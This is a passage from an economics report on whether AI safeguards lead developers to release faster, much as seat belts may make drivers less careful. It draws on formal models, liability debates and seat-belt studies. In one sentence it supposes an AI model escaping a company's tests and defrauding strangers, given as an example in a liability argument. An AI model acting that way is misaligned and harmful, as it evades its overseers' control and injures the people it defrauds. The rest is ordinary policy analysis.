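Suppose Trammell's lab gains nothing from going above *C* = 2, perhaps because its engineers cannot build anything better or extra running costs would exceed extra revenue. The chance of survival is still exp(−*C*/*S*). The table compares a lab that counts none of outsiders' loss with one that counts 1 percent of a loss of 100. Both labs set *k* at zero.

| Safety work, *S* | Capability, no share counted | Survival | Capability, 1% counted | Survival |
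|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 2 | 61% | 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 2 | 78% | 2 | 78% |

The lab that counts none of the harm reaches the limit when safety work, *S*, is 2. Doubling *S* to 4 and then to 8 raises survival from 37 percent to 61 percent and then to 78 percent, the full gain an engineer would expect. Without the limit, survival would stay at 37 percent.

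The more considerate lab begins by releasing nothing. As safety work increases, it becomes less cautious until it too reaches the capability limit, at *S* = 3. More safety work helps only after that point. Trammell expects this fall and later rise to be typical when capability has a limit and people prefer life without AI to a catastrophe. From *S* = 3 onward the two labs behave identically, so concern for outsiders no longer affects what the second lab does.

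Trammell finds the sudden change at the limit implausible. Making aeroplanes 1 percent safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, though by less than 1 percent. A real developer close to its limit would therefore offset a little of each improvement.

### A developer with two risks

The lab in Trammell's model faces a single catastrophe that harms everyone, so no safeguard can protect the lab without also protecting outsiders. The following example, which is original to this report and uses round numbers, separates the risk to the lab from the risk to outsiders.

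A developer chooses a release speed, *c*. Its benefit is *B* ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of speed is worth the same amount to it. Each unit of speed also brings an expected loss of *r* to the developer and an expected harm of *h* to outsiders. The developer's internalized share of the outsiders' harm is *a*, and it chooses *c* to maximize

*B* ln *c* − (*r* + *ah*)*c*

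A little more speed is worth *B*/*c* per unit and costs *r* + *ah* per unit. The developer stops where these are equal, so

*c*\* = *B*/(*r* + *ah*)

and outsiders suffer *hc*\*.

Let *B* = 10, *r* = 1, *h* = 10 and *a* = 5 percent. For each unit of speed, the developer counts a harm of 1 to itself and 0.5 to outsiders. It chooses a speed of 6.7, which causes outsiders a harm of 67.

A self-protecting safeguard that halves *r* lowers the counted cost from 1.5 to 1. The developer then raises its speed to 10, which raises outsiders' harm to 100. The developer's own expected loss falls from 6.7 to 5, so it is right to think the safeguard has made it safer. Peltzman's driver was in the same position with a seat belt.

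By contrast, a third-party safeguard that halves *h* lowers the counted cost only to 1.25, because the developer was ignoring most of the harm. Speed rises to 8, and outsiders' harm falls to 40. It would have fallen to 33 if speed had not changed, so the added speed offsets 20 percent of the reduction.

The developer values the safeguard that increases outsiders' harm more than twice as much as the one that reduces it. Halving *r* is worth 4.1 to the developer, in the same units as *B*, but adds 33 to outsiders' harm. Halving *h* removes 27 from that harm but is worth only 1.8 to the developer.

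The next table repeats the halving of *h* for developers that count different shares.

| Share of outsiders' harm counted | Harm before | Harm after, if speed did not change | Harm after the developer responds | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | None |
| 5% | 67 | 33 | 40 | 20% |
| 100% | 9.1 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 83% |

The developer that ignores harm to outsiders does not respond to the safeguard, as this view predicts. But with the safeguard in place, it does six times as much harm as the developer that counts all harm and offsets most of the safeguard's benefit.

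### When an offset is wasteful

Energy economists have studied a close parallel, the "rebound effect". A more efficient appliance is cheaper to run, so people use it more and save less energy than engineers predicted. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of a new air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owners use an extra 1 kilowatt-hour by running it more, the rebound is 10 percent.

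The owners also enjoy a cooler house, so the extra use makes society worse off only if the harm to other people, such as pollution from a dirty power station, is larger than the owners' gains.

The same test applies to the two developers that responded to the halving of *h*. The one that counts everything raises its speed from 0.9 to 1.7, which brings it 6.1 more benefit but adds 4.5 to the combined harm to itself and outsiders. Its 83 percent offset therefore leaves society about 1.5 better off than if it had kept its old speed. The developer that counts 5 percent gains 1.8 in benefit by speeding up, but adds 1.3 to its own risk and 6.7 to outsiders' harm. Its offset is only 20 percent, yet it leaves society about 6.2 worse off.

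An offset is wasteful when the developer does not pay for the harm the offset adds. But a developer could take outsiders' losses into account as a matter of conscience, without compensating anyone. The total of gains and losses would be the same as if it had paid, and the victims would still have a grievance.

### How much depends on the formula

The logarithm in the example determines how strongly the developer responds to risk. If the counted cost per unit of speed halves, speed doubles. Economists call this responsiveness an elasticity, and here it equals 1. Gillingham and colleagues explain that if the elasticity of an appliance's use to its running cost is 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign), extra use cancels half of the energy saving from a small improvement in efficiency.

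For a third-party safeguard, that figure needs an adjustment, because outsiders' harm is only part of the cost that the developer counts. The offset to a small improvement is

elasticity × *ah*/(*r* + *ah*)

where the fraction is the part of the counted cost that comes from harm to outsiders. With *a* at 5 percent, the fraction is one third. The next table keeps the same starting point and changes the elasticity. The offsets are for a halving of *h*, which is a large improvement, so they differ somewhat from the formula.

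| Elasticity | Outsiders' harm after halving *r* | Outsiders' harm after halving *h* | Offset to halving *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 37 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 150 | 48 | 44% |

In every row, the self-protecting safeguard raises outsiders' harm above 67 and the third-party safeguard lowers it, though the size of the change varies a great deal. If *a* is zero, the fraction is zero and so is the offset, whatever the elasticity. This does not depend on the logarithm.

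The result for conscientious developers is less certain. With an elasticity of 2, a developer that counts all of the harm would respond to the halving of *h* by speeding up enough to raise outsiders' harm by 68 percent. Gillingham and colleagues find little support for the idea that improvements in energy efficiency raise total energy use. In 2024, Trammell knew of no comparable measurements for AI. It also would not be safe to infer the response to safeguards from the response to, say, legal costs. Some studies find that drivers react less to a car's fuel efficiency than to the price of fuel, while others find an equal or larger reaction.

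Safeguards can also be expensive, though the example has treated them as free. Gillingham and colleagues warn against confusing a costless efficiency improvement with one that results from a policy, because the policy may also raise a product's price or change what it does. An AI safeguard might need extra computing power or block legitimate requests. If the safeguard that halves *h* also costs the developer 0.25 per unit of speed, the developer with *a* = 5 percent stays at its old speed and outsiders get the full benefit. A more expensive safeguard would slow the developer down and reduce harm by more than engineers expected.

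A developer might also follow a fixed rule instead of weighing trade-offs. Suppose it cares nothing for outsiders but has promised to keep their expected harm at or below 20. It can release at a speed of 2 when *h* is 10, and at 4 when *h* falls to 5. Outsiders' harm stays at 20, so the offset is complete, as in Wilde's theory of target risk. This continues until *h* falls to 2 and the developer reaches a speed of 10, the most it wants. After that, outsiders get the full benefit of any further fall in *h*. Even while the offset is complete, the rule protects outsiders far better than having no rule, because without it the developer would release at 10 from the start and their harm would begin at 100.

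The developers discussed so far have known how well their safeguards work. In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) consider people who underestimate danger, especially at intermediate levels of risk. In their model, a safety improvement can lead people to choose a level of risk that they misjudge more badly, which leaves them worse off. They also describe the economist Kip Viscusi's study of the child-resistant medicine caps that American regulators required in 1972. Viscusi attributed about 3,500 additional poisonings of young children a year to the rule. Parents care about their children, so indifference cannot explain such a result, but misplaced confidence in the caps might.

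Overestimating a safeguard makes the developer that counts everything much more dangerous. If the safeguard halves *h* but this developer believes it has removed 90 percent of the harm, the developer chooses a speed of 5, and outsiders' harm rises from 9.1 to 25. The same mistake doesn't affect the developer that ignores outsiders, because it doesn't consider their harm when choosing its speed.

### A safeguard that lowers both risks

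Few real safeguards protect only one side. Better protection against hackers, for instance, might spare a developer the theft of its model and spare strangers the attacks that thieves could carry out with it. In the example, outsiders' harm can also be written as

*hc*\* = *B*/(*r*/*h* + *a*)

Apart from *B* and *a*, outsiders' harm depends only on the ratio of *r* to *h*. A safeguard that halves both risks leaves that ratio unchanged. The developer doubles its speed, and outsiders' harm stays the same, whatever share of it the developer counts. Even a developer that ignores outsiders will cancel their benefit from such a safeguard, because it responds to the reduction in its own risk. Trammell's lab did the same when *k* was zero, meaning it counted none of outsiders' loss.

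If a safeguard halved both risks, outsiders would keep part of the benefit with an elasticity below 1 and end up worse off with an elasticity above 1. With the logarithm, they gain only if the safeguard lowers their risk by a larger proportion than the developer's. For the developer that counts 5 percent, a safeguard that cuts *h* by half and *r* by a fifth lowers outsiders' harm from 67 to 48, an offset of 43 percent. One that cuts *r* by half and *h* by a fifth raises their harm to 89, even though engineers testing it at a fixed release speed would correctly find that it made both the company and the public safer.

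## The view that markets already restrain developers and that outsiders also gain

The optimistic view of AI developers depends on two points that the two-risk example left out. First, much of a developer's own expected loss can come from dissatisfied customers, and the more they punish failures, the less anyone else has to restrain the developer. Second, a faster release may benefit outsiders as well as harm them.

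### What business customers will pay for

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it has a reason to make the model safer because the agencies will pay more for one that causes fewer accidents.

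The provider first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides whether to add safety training of its own and, finally, how much to sell. An agency adds training until any more would cost more than it saves in accidents. Each agency therefore has a target for total safety training and supplies whatever part of it the provider has not.

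So as long as the agencies do some training themselves, extra training by the provider doesn't make the chatbots any safer. Each agency cuts its own training by an equivalent amount, and the total stays on target. The agencies offset the improvement completely by spending less on safety, without anyone speeding up. The total rises only when the provider's training exceeds the target by itself.

Competition raises the target for safety training above what the agencies would like as a group. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but its rivals lose those customers. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and doubling the training halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency aims for 53 percent more safety training than would maximize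 the industry's profit. That is still about 3 percent less than would be best for the companies and their customers combined, ignoring any harm from accidents that the companies don't pay for.

However, a more crowded market isn't always safer. More rivals reduce each agency's profits, so each agency spends less on safety. The provider spends more on safety, because its training benefits every agency at once.

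The provider may still do too little training. It pays for all of its own training but recovers only part of the gain through higher fees. If bargaining splits the gain equally, the agencies pay a flat subscription, and the provider needs four times as much data to double its effect, then the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximize joint profit, assuming the agencies are also doing some. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but this doesn't happen because they negotiate separately. Moving some of their existing liability to the provider wouldn't help either, since the provider would recover the cost through its fees.

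Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. An accident hurts the companies only through lost reputation or penalties, so harm to a stranger affects them only if customers or regulators react to it. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a safeguard that stops somebody else from building a weapon.

Safety can have a rebound effect even for ordinary errors. In an extension of the model, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that no fine covers. Safer AI lowers the cost of each sale, so the firms sell more. If each sale carries some harm that training cannot remove, the extra sales add to that harm, and the best amount of safety spending can be lower than if the harm were ignored.

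### A firm that uses less AI as AI improves

Customers can also restrain developers by using their products less. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI, knowing that attackers might take control of it. More capable AI is more productive, but firms may also give it more access to data and more freedom to act, which makes a break-in more damaging. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

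Let θ be the capability of the AI, α how widely the firm uses it and *d* the firm's spending on defence. The damage that a break-in does depends on λ, and μ measures how well the firm is organized to use AI. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)]λαθ − *d*

The first two terms are the gain in productivity minus the cost of reorganizing work. The third is the chance of a break-in, α/(α + *d*), multiplied by the damage, λαθ. Once the firm has chosen the best level of defence, its best level of use is

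α\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

provided that λθ is at least 1. (Below that, defence costs more than it saves, and a different formula applies.)

Higher capability raises both θ and the term that the firm subtracts for security, and the security term grows faster whenever θ is below λ. So if breaches are costly enough, better AI leads the firm to use less of it. Choi sets λ at 2 for healthcare, because a healthcare data breach costs about twice the global average, and sets μ at 2. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the healthcare firm's use of AI falls from 1.5 to 1, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. In retail, where breaches are cheaper, use rises throughout. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how much AI hospitals use.

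The healthcare firm would even turn down a more capable model, because it earns 1.13 with a capability of 0.5 and 0.50 with a capability of 2. Choi notes that pressure from rivals could make such a firm upgrade anyway. The firm also loses its reason to refuse if it gives the AI only the access each task requires, because greater capability then no longer makes a break-in worse.

A developer that wants to sell to hospitals therefore has a good commercial reason to help them contain break-ins. But Choi finds that firms use more AI when break-ins do less damage, and the formulas imply that this response can be very large. Suppose better containment lowers λ from 2 to 1.25 for the healthcare firm at a capability of 2. If the firm changed nothing else, its expected loss from break-ins would fall from 2 to 1.25. Instead, it raises its use of AI from 1 to 1.84 and spends less on defence per unit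 of use. Its expected loss rises to 2.9, an offset of about 220 percent. If outsiders' expected losses are proportional to the firm's, they also rise by 45 percent, and they fall below their original level only when λ is under about 0.3.

Choi uses *e* for the damage to outsiders per unit of damage to the firm. Choi assumed the values of *e* below, and capability is again 2. The fifth column applies Choi's formula for a planner who controls both use and defence. The last column is for a regulator who controls only use.

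| Sector | λ | *e* | Use the firm chooses | Best use with control of defence too | Best use with control of use alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Every firm uses more AI than would be best for society, even the healthcare firm that had cut back as AI improved. The financial firm bears half of the total loss, compared with 5 percent in the two-risk example, but it still uses about three and a half times as much AI as the planner would choose.

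However, Choi's planner subtracts the harm to outsiders without counting any benefit to them. A hospital that used no AI might avoid some data breaches but give its patients worse treatment.

### How much of the benefit goes to other people

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in businesses outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation over the whole postwar period, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators capture about 7 percent at first, and their advantage then fades.

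According to Nordhaus, the rise in the value of "new economy" technology companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep around 90 percent of the gains from much faster productivity growth. The historical share was about 2 percent.

If an AI developer also kept 2.2 percent of the value it created, other people would gain about $44 for every dollar it earned, so a delay that slightly reduced its earnings could cost them much more. Many of these people would be customers who pay lower prices, not third parties. The people harmed by AI may be a different group, and someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted scam is not compensated by the money shoppers elsewhere save. Still, any judgment about the best release speed for society has to count the shoppers' gains.

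The developer in the two-risk example counted 5 percent of outsiders' harm and chose a release speed of 6.7. The table below adds a gain for other people that depends on speed in the same way as the developer's own gain.

| Other people's gain for each 1 that the developer gains | Best speed, counting everyone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 41 |

The developer goes at the right speed when it keeps 13.6 percent of the total benefit. It goes more than seven times too fast if nobody else gains, and about six times too slowly if it keeps only Nordhaus's share. So an observer who knows only that the developer ignores most of the harm cannot tell whether it is going too fast.

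These results assume that other people's gains respond to speed as the developer's do. Nordhaus's estimate concerns the value of innovations, which may be much larger than the value of having them slightly sooner. If a rival will offer a similar model a few months later, people would get nearly all of the benefit at any release speed. Their total gain could be as large as in the last row, but this developer's speed would not affect it, and the best speed would return to 0.9. Any harm that the rival would cause anyway should also be left out of the calculation. The value of an earlier release varies widely by use. A drug that arrives a year sooner may save a patient's life, but a delay in getting a better writing assistant usually does little harm.

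Harm may also grow faster than benefit. In the example, harm rises in proportion to speed, while each doubling of speed adds the same benefit. Doubling speed from 41 to 82 would add about 315 in benefits and 455 in losses. So even benefits as large as Nordhaus estimated would not justify unlimited speed.

### Charging for the misuse of a general-purpose technology

If developers keep so little of the benefit, making them pay for all of the harm could discourage them from releasing useful products. With the gains in the table's last row, charging the developer for all harm would reduce its speed from 6.7 to 0.9, when the best speed is 41. Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, points to a case outside AI, in which patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. (The finding is from Galasso and Luo.)

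In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball makes a related argument about customers who misuse AI. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. Ball argues that these technologies have so many uses that making their providers pay for every misuse would come close to charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

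Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm. Ball thinks this test would hardly limit an AI developer's liability, because people use intelligence in everything they do. In Ball's thought experiment, humans still have the minds of apes when someone discovers a spring whose water gives them full human intelligence. If the seller of the water had to pay for everything anyone ever did with it, nobody would stay in the business for long.

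Ball still accepts that a sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of the harm to outsiders. If a model escaped from a company's tests and began defrauding strangers, Ball thinks the company should probably be liable. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, Ball would consider it unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and taxpayers, since developers could often deal with it more efficiently. But Ball would use certified private regulators instead of lawsuits over misuse.

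The disagreement is therefore over which harms developers should pay for and how. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, ask why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones, and identify six factors that make it more or less persuasive to defend a technology by pointing to its generality. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, favours negligence law for general-purpose models partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others.

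The comparison with telephones is also weaker for a company that can detect and refuse dangerous requests. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, which is the developer's job. The comparison fits developers of models that anyone can download better, because they often cannot monitor requests.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, Ball suggests that developers and business customers could divide most risks by contract, perhaps with terms for compensating bystanders. A reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. The bystander could also have done little to prevent the harm, while the developer could have spent more on safety. Ball does not expect contracts alone to deal with catastrophes, and doubts that liability alone would help much either, since managers tend not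 to think about such extreme losses.

Unpaid benefits are a reason to reward developers, and a government can do that while still charging them for harm. The third row of the table shows why it might want to do both. In that row, the benefits and harms that the developer ignores happen to balance, so its speed of 6.7 is exactly right, but it still chooses the wrong safeguards. A safeguard that halved outsiders' harm would spare them 33 at that speed, but it is worth only 1.8 to the developer, which would not build it at a cost of 5. If the government paid the developer for other people's gains and charged it for all of the harm, the developer would still choose a speed of 6.7. The safeguard would then be worth about 44 to the developer, which would build it.

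American vaccine policy is a rough example of how a government can keep a beneficial product on sale and still compensate people injured by it. Ball recounts that lawsuits had made vaccines much harder to make and sell, so the government created a separate compensation programme. By one estimate, victims receive 85 percent of the damages under that programme, compared with about half in injury lawsuits generally.

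### Waiting to learn or learning by use

The calculations so far assume that people know how much harm a faster release would do. When they don't, going slowly gives them time to find out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology while society learns how risky it is. In the model, it is best for adoption to start slowly and speed up later. Businesses that bear only part of the damage don't adopt at this pace. A single rule for all industries helps, but it is generally not enough to correct this.

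The version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* published in 2024 concludes that faster growth in a technology's productivity calls for slower adoption when the damage it could do would be large and proportional to that productivity. Each year of delay forgoes more benefits, but the potential damage grows too, so it becomes more important to learn about the danger before relying on the technology.

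Gans questions whether waiting would teach people much. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in the real world. If use is the only way to learn, delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of any harm. The case for early adoption is stronger if people can withdraw the technology later.

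Whether it is worth waiting to adopt a risky technology depends on where information about its harms will come from. Suppose full use of a technology is worth 10 a year, but there is a one-in-five chance that it also does 100 of damage a year. Adopting it fully without knowing whether it does this damage would lose 10 a year on average. If laboratory research will find out within a year, it is best to wait. If the only way to find out is to use the technology, waiting achieves nothing. Using it at 5 percent of full scale for a year would lose 0.5 on average, after which there would be a four-in-five chance of gaining 10 every year. Full adoption in the first year would provide the same information but lose 20 times as much on average.

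The need to learn from use therefore supports an early trial more than a rapid release to everyone. Gans's 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms early enough to limit them.

Trials suit diffuse harms, which tend to grow with the number of users, but they are much less suitable for a catastrophe that a single user could cause. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, offering it to 5 percent of customers lowers the chance that the wrong person has access, but would not make an attack less deadly. The public might learn about the danger from the attack itself, whereas testing before release could reveal it with far less harm.

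Somebody has to measure even diffuse harms and respond to them. A developer that loses nothing when its model spreads misinformation has no financial reason to measure how much the model spreads, or to slow down if researchers measure it.

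## Did protected drivers endanger pedestrians?

Governments count road deaths, and by 1990 about 40 countries required drivers to wear seat belts, so researchers can check whether better-protected drivers then killed more people outside their cars.

### Why researchers count deaths outside the car

Seat belts help people survive a crash but may also lead drivers to crash more often, and the number of people who die inside cars reflects both effects. Belts can change the number of pedestrian deaths only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as more drivers buckle up.

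Counts of deaths inside cars can also be misleading because careful people tend to buckle up first. Unbelted drivers had about 53 percent more crashes than belted ones, according to *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Science Serving Society, 1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans. A law that raises belt use from 20 to 40 percent therefore mostly adds people who were already unlikely to crash. Evans calculates that such a law would cut deaths among the people it covers by 6.7 percent, compared with 8.9 percent if all drivers were equally likely to crash. Someone who expected the higher figure might blame the gap on reckless driving, even though nobody had changed how they drove.

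Peltzman separated the two groups of deaths in the 1975 study that found an almost complete offset. He used the past relationship between death rates and economic and other variables to predict deaths after the rules took effect, then compared the prediction with actual deaths. The result depends heavily on which variables go into the prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both the model and its conclusion, arguing that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham, who found a much smaller response, also used data over time. The rules applied to new cars nationwide, so no state without them could serve as a comparison.

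### Britain's law of 1983

Britain provided a sharper test on 31 January 1983, when it began requiring drivers and front-seat passengers in cars and light vans to wear belts. Belt use jumped from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent. The government asked Harvey and Durbin, two statisticians at the London School of Economics, for an independent assessment. *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) used monthly figures to estimate how casualties changed for each type of road user. Evans gives their results.

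| Road user | Killed or seriously injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −23% | −18% |
| Front-seat passengers | −30% | −25% |
| Rear-seat passengers | +3% | +27% |
| Pedestrians | −0.5% | +8% |
| Cyclists | +5% | +13% |

None of the changes in the first column was statistically significant for the three groups that the law did not cover. The rise in deaths among rear-seat passengers was highly significant, and the rises among pedestrians and cyclists were borderline.

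Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to blame changes in driving, because more dangerous driving should have increased injuries as well as deaths. They called the rise in rear-seat deaths an "unexplained mystery", according to Hansard's *Seat Belts*, the record of a House of Commons debate in January 1986 on whether to make the law permanent. Opponents of the law trusted the death figures more, citing the British Medical Association's evidence that a "serious" injury could be anything from a broken finger to total paralysis, and that 70 percent of cyclists' injuries went unreported. Deaths are easier to count accurately, but they are fewer, so chance affects the figures more.

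The figures for deaths and for deaths and serious injuries combined may also be easier to reconcile than Harvey and Durbin thought. If cars hit the same number of pedestrians but at slightly higher speeds, some people who would have been seriously injured die instead. Deaths then rise, while the combined total may hardly change.

Rear-seat deaths probably rose simply because some passengers moved to the back to avoid wearing a belt. Evans finds this explanation convincing, partly because the alternative would require belts to be implausibly effective. If severe crashes had risen by 27 percent, then by his simplest formula belts would have had to prevent about 55 percent of deaths among wearers to bring drivers' deaths down by 18 percent. His own estimate of belts' effectiveness was 41 percent.

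The British figures for deaths inside cars also can't establish whether drivers took more risks. Evans's formula predicts a 26 percent fall in front-seat deaths, while Harvey and Durbin's estimates average 20 percent. An 8 percent rise in severe crashes would explain the gap, and pedestrian deaths rose by 8 percent. But observers counted belts in daylight, and fewer people may have buckled up at night. If true belt use was therefore a tenth lower than recorded, the formula predicts a 21 percent fall with no change in driving.

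Another test for a change in driving is to compare vehicles whose drivers had to wear belts with vehicles whose drivers did not. In a House of Lords exchange in December 1985 (Hansard, 1985), Lord Monson said that in the two years after the law, vehicles it covered killed or seriously injured 6.3 percent more pedestrians and 18.4 percent more cyclists, while casualties from other vehicles fell. The minister replied that other vehicles had also seriously injured more cyclists. He added that car traffic was growing faster than other traffic, and that lorries were increasingly using motorways and bypasses, where they would meet fewer pedestrians.

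The geographer John Adams, the law's best-known critic, argues that it moved danger from motorists to everyone else. In *Seat belts*, he points out that for every 100 people who died in cars, the number who died on foot or on bicycles rose from 81 in 1982 to 100 in 1983. However, a 19 percent fall in car deaths would produce the same rise even if pedestrian and cyclist deaths stayed the same.

Adams has a stronger case when he quotes supporters of the law, who accepted in 2008 that extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists had accompanied it. They estimated that it saved a net 164 lives in its first year, and argued that rejecting every measure that harms some people while benefiting others would severely constrain safety policy. Adams compared this to a lottery that kills healthy people so that surgeons can give their organs to several others.

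The government's own figures are consistent with a large offset. In the Commons debate, the minister said that the law saved 450 to 500 lives a year if it had caused none of the extra deaths among rear-seat passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, and at least 200 if it had caused all of them. In that worst case, the extra deaths would have cancelled more than half of the benefit, though some of those killed were probably passengers who had changed seats.

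A campaign against drink-driving in the same year complicates the estimates further. Opponents said that deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. fell by 23 percent in 1983, compared with 3 percent at other times, and that new breath-testing machines caused much of the drop. The minister answered that the fall began in February, with the belt law, but the machines didn't arrive until May. If the opponents were right, the belt law saved fewer motorists than the government believed. The rise in pedestrian deaths would also be harder to explain without a change in driving, since fewer drunk drivers should have made the roads safer for pedestrians too.

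Evidence from other countries was mixed. Opponents in the debate cited an unpublished government review of eight European countries, in which pedestrian injuries had risen after every belt law. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each country, the chance of eight rises would be one in 256. But most of these laws came within a few years of one another, so the same economic or traffic trends could have affected several countries. More than 80 experts from 14 nations discussed belt laws at a 1985 workshop and, according to *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Use Laws* (1986) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found little data to support risk compensation.

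### Fifty states and a problem of cause and effect

American states adopted seat belt laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with a law to states still without one. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. The first law, New York's, took effect in December 1984, and by the end of the period only New Hampshire had no such law.

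Cohen and Einav had data on how many people wore belts, as well as on the laws. But simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, and a state where deaths are rising may run a campaign to promote belts. Either could make belts appear to cause deaths. In the simplest comparison, states with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav think this problem misled earlier researchers who reported compensating behaviour.

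They first removed lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country in a given year. They then used the laws as an "instrument", meaning something that changes belt use but has no other connection with deaths. This takes two steps:

1. They estimated how much the laws raised belt use. A law that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, known as primary enforcement, raised it by about 22 percentage points. A law that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, known as secondary enforcement, raised it by about 11. Upgrading from secondary to primary added about 13.
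2. They compared deaths with only the part of belt use that the laws explained, leaving out people who had buckled up because the roads were dangerous.

The method fails if states passed belt laws because deaths were rising, or if the laws affected driving other than through belt use. Cohen and Einav found no sign that trends in deaths predicted when a state would pass a law. Legislative calendars and politics seemed to matter more, and opponents mostly argued about personal freedom and discriminatory policing.

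In the instrumental-variable estimate, each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 occupants' lives a year nationally. Raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Cohen and Einav attribute the difference to how the government measured belt use, not to reckless driving. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together, or among pedestrians alone.

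The results rule out the possibility that extra deaths outside cars cancelled all the lives saved inside them, but they leave room for a substantial partial offset. In one version of the analysis, the central estimate is about 13 extra deaths outside cars for every 100 lives saved inside them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer deaths to 40 more, treating the estimate for occupants as exact. In another version, based on percentage changes, the central estimate is a small fall in deaths outside cars.

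Cohen and Einav also found that deaths outside cars were about 8 percent higher under primary enforcement when they compared deaths directly with seat belt laws and measured changes in percentage terms. This result disappeared when they measured the change in the death rate itself. They doubted that belts were responsible but could not identify the cause.

### What another 22 years of data added

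Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis of the laws and extended it to 2019. By then another 21 states had upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, while the estimates for secondary laws were smaller and less consistent. In the paper's main estimates, none of the laws had a significant effect on deaths outside cars.

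They also used a newer statistical method. The standard method can use states that already have a law as the comparison group for states that adopt one later. If a law's effect grows over time, this biases the comparison because the early states are still changing. The newer method compares states that adopted a given type of law only with states that never did. The main results for deaths outside cars did not change.

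The estimates changed when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, rather than counting Wyoming as much as California as in the main analysis. The table shows the weighted estimates for upgrades from secondary to primary enforcement, as approximate percentages of the earlier death rate.

| Years and method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1997, standard | −1% (not significant) | +14% |
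| 1983–2019, standard | −4% | +3% (not significant) |
| 1983–2019, newer method | −2% (not significant) | +9% |

Anderson and colleagues say the increases are consistent with drivers taking more risks. In the first row, the rise outside cars is larger than the fall inside them, even in absolute numbers, so it would more than offset that fall.

There are two reasons for doubt. Only five states and the District of Columbia had upgraded by 1997, and California was by far the largest, so the weighted estimate for those years depends heavily on what else was happening in California. The pattern across laws also doesn't fit risk compensation. Belt use rose more in states that went straight to primary enforcement than in states that upgraded, so drivers in the first group should have become more reckless. But in the weighted estimates, deaths outside cars fell slightly in those states, and the fall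 was not statistically significant.

With so many laws, periods and methods compared, a few significant results could arise by chance. Still, the increases are a reason not to treat the main result as proof that outsiders were safe.

### What the road studies can miss

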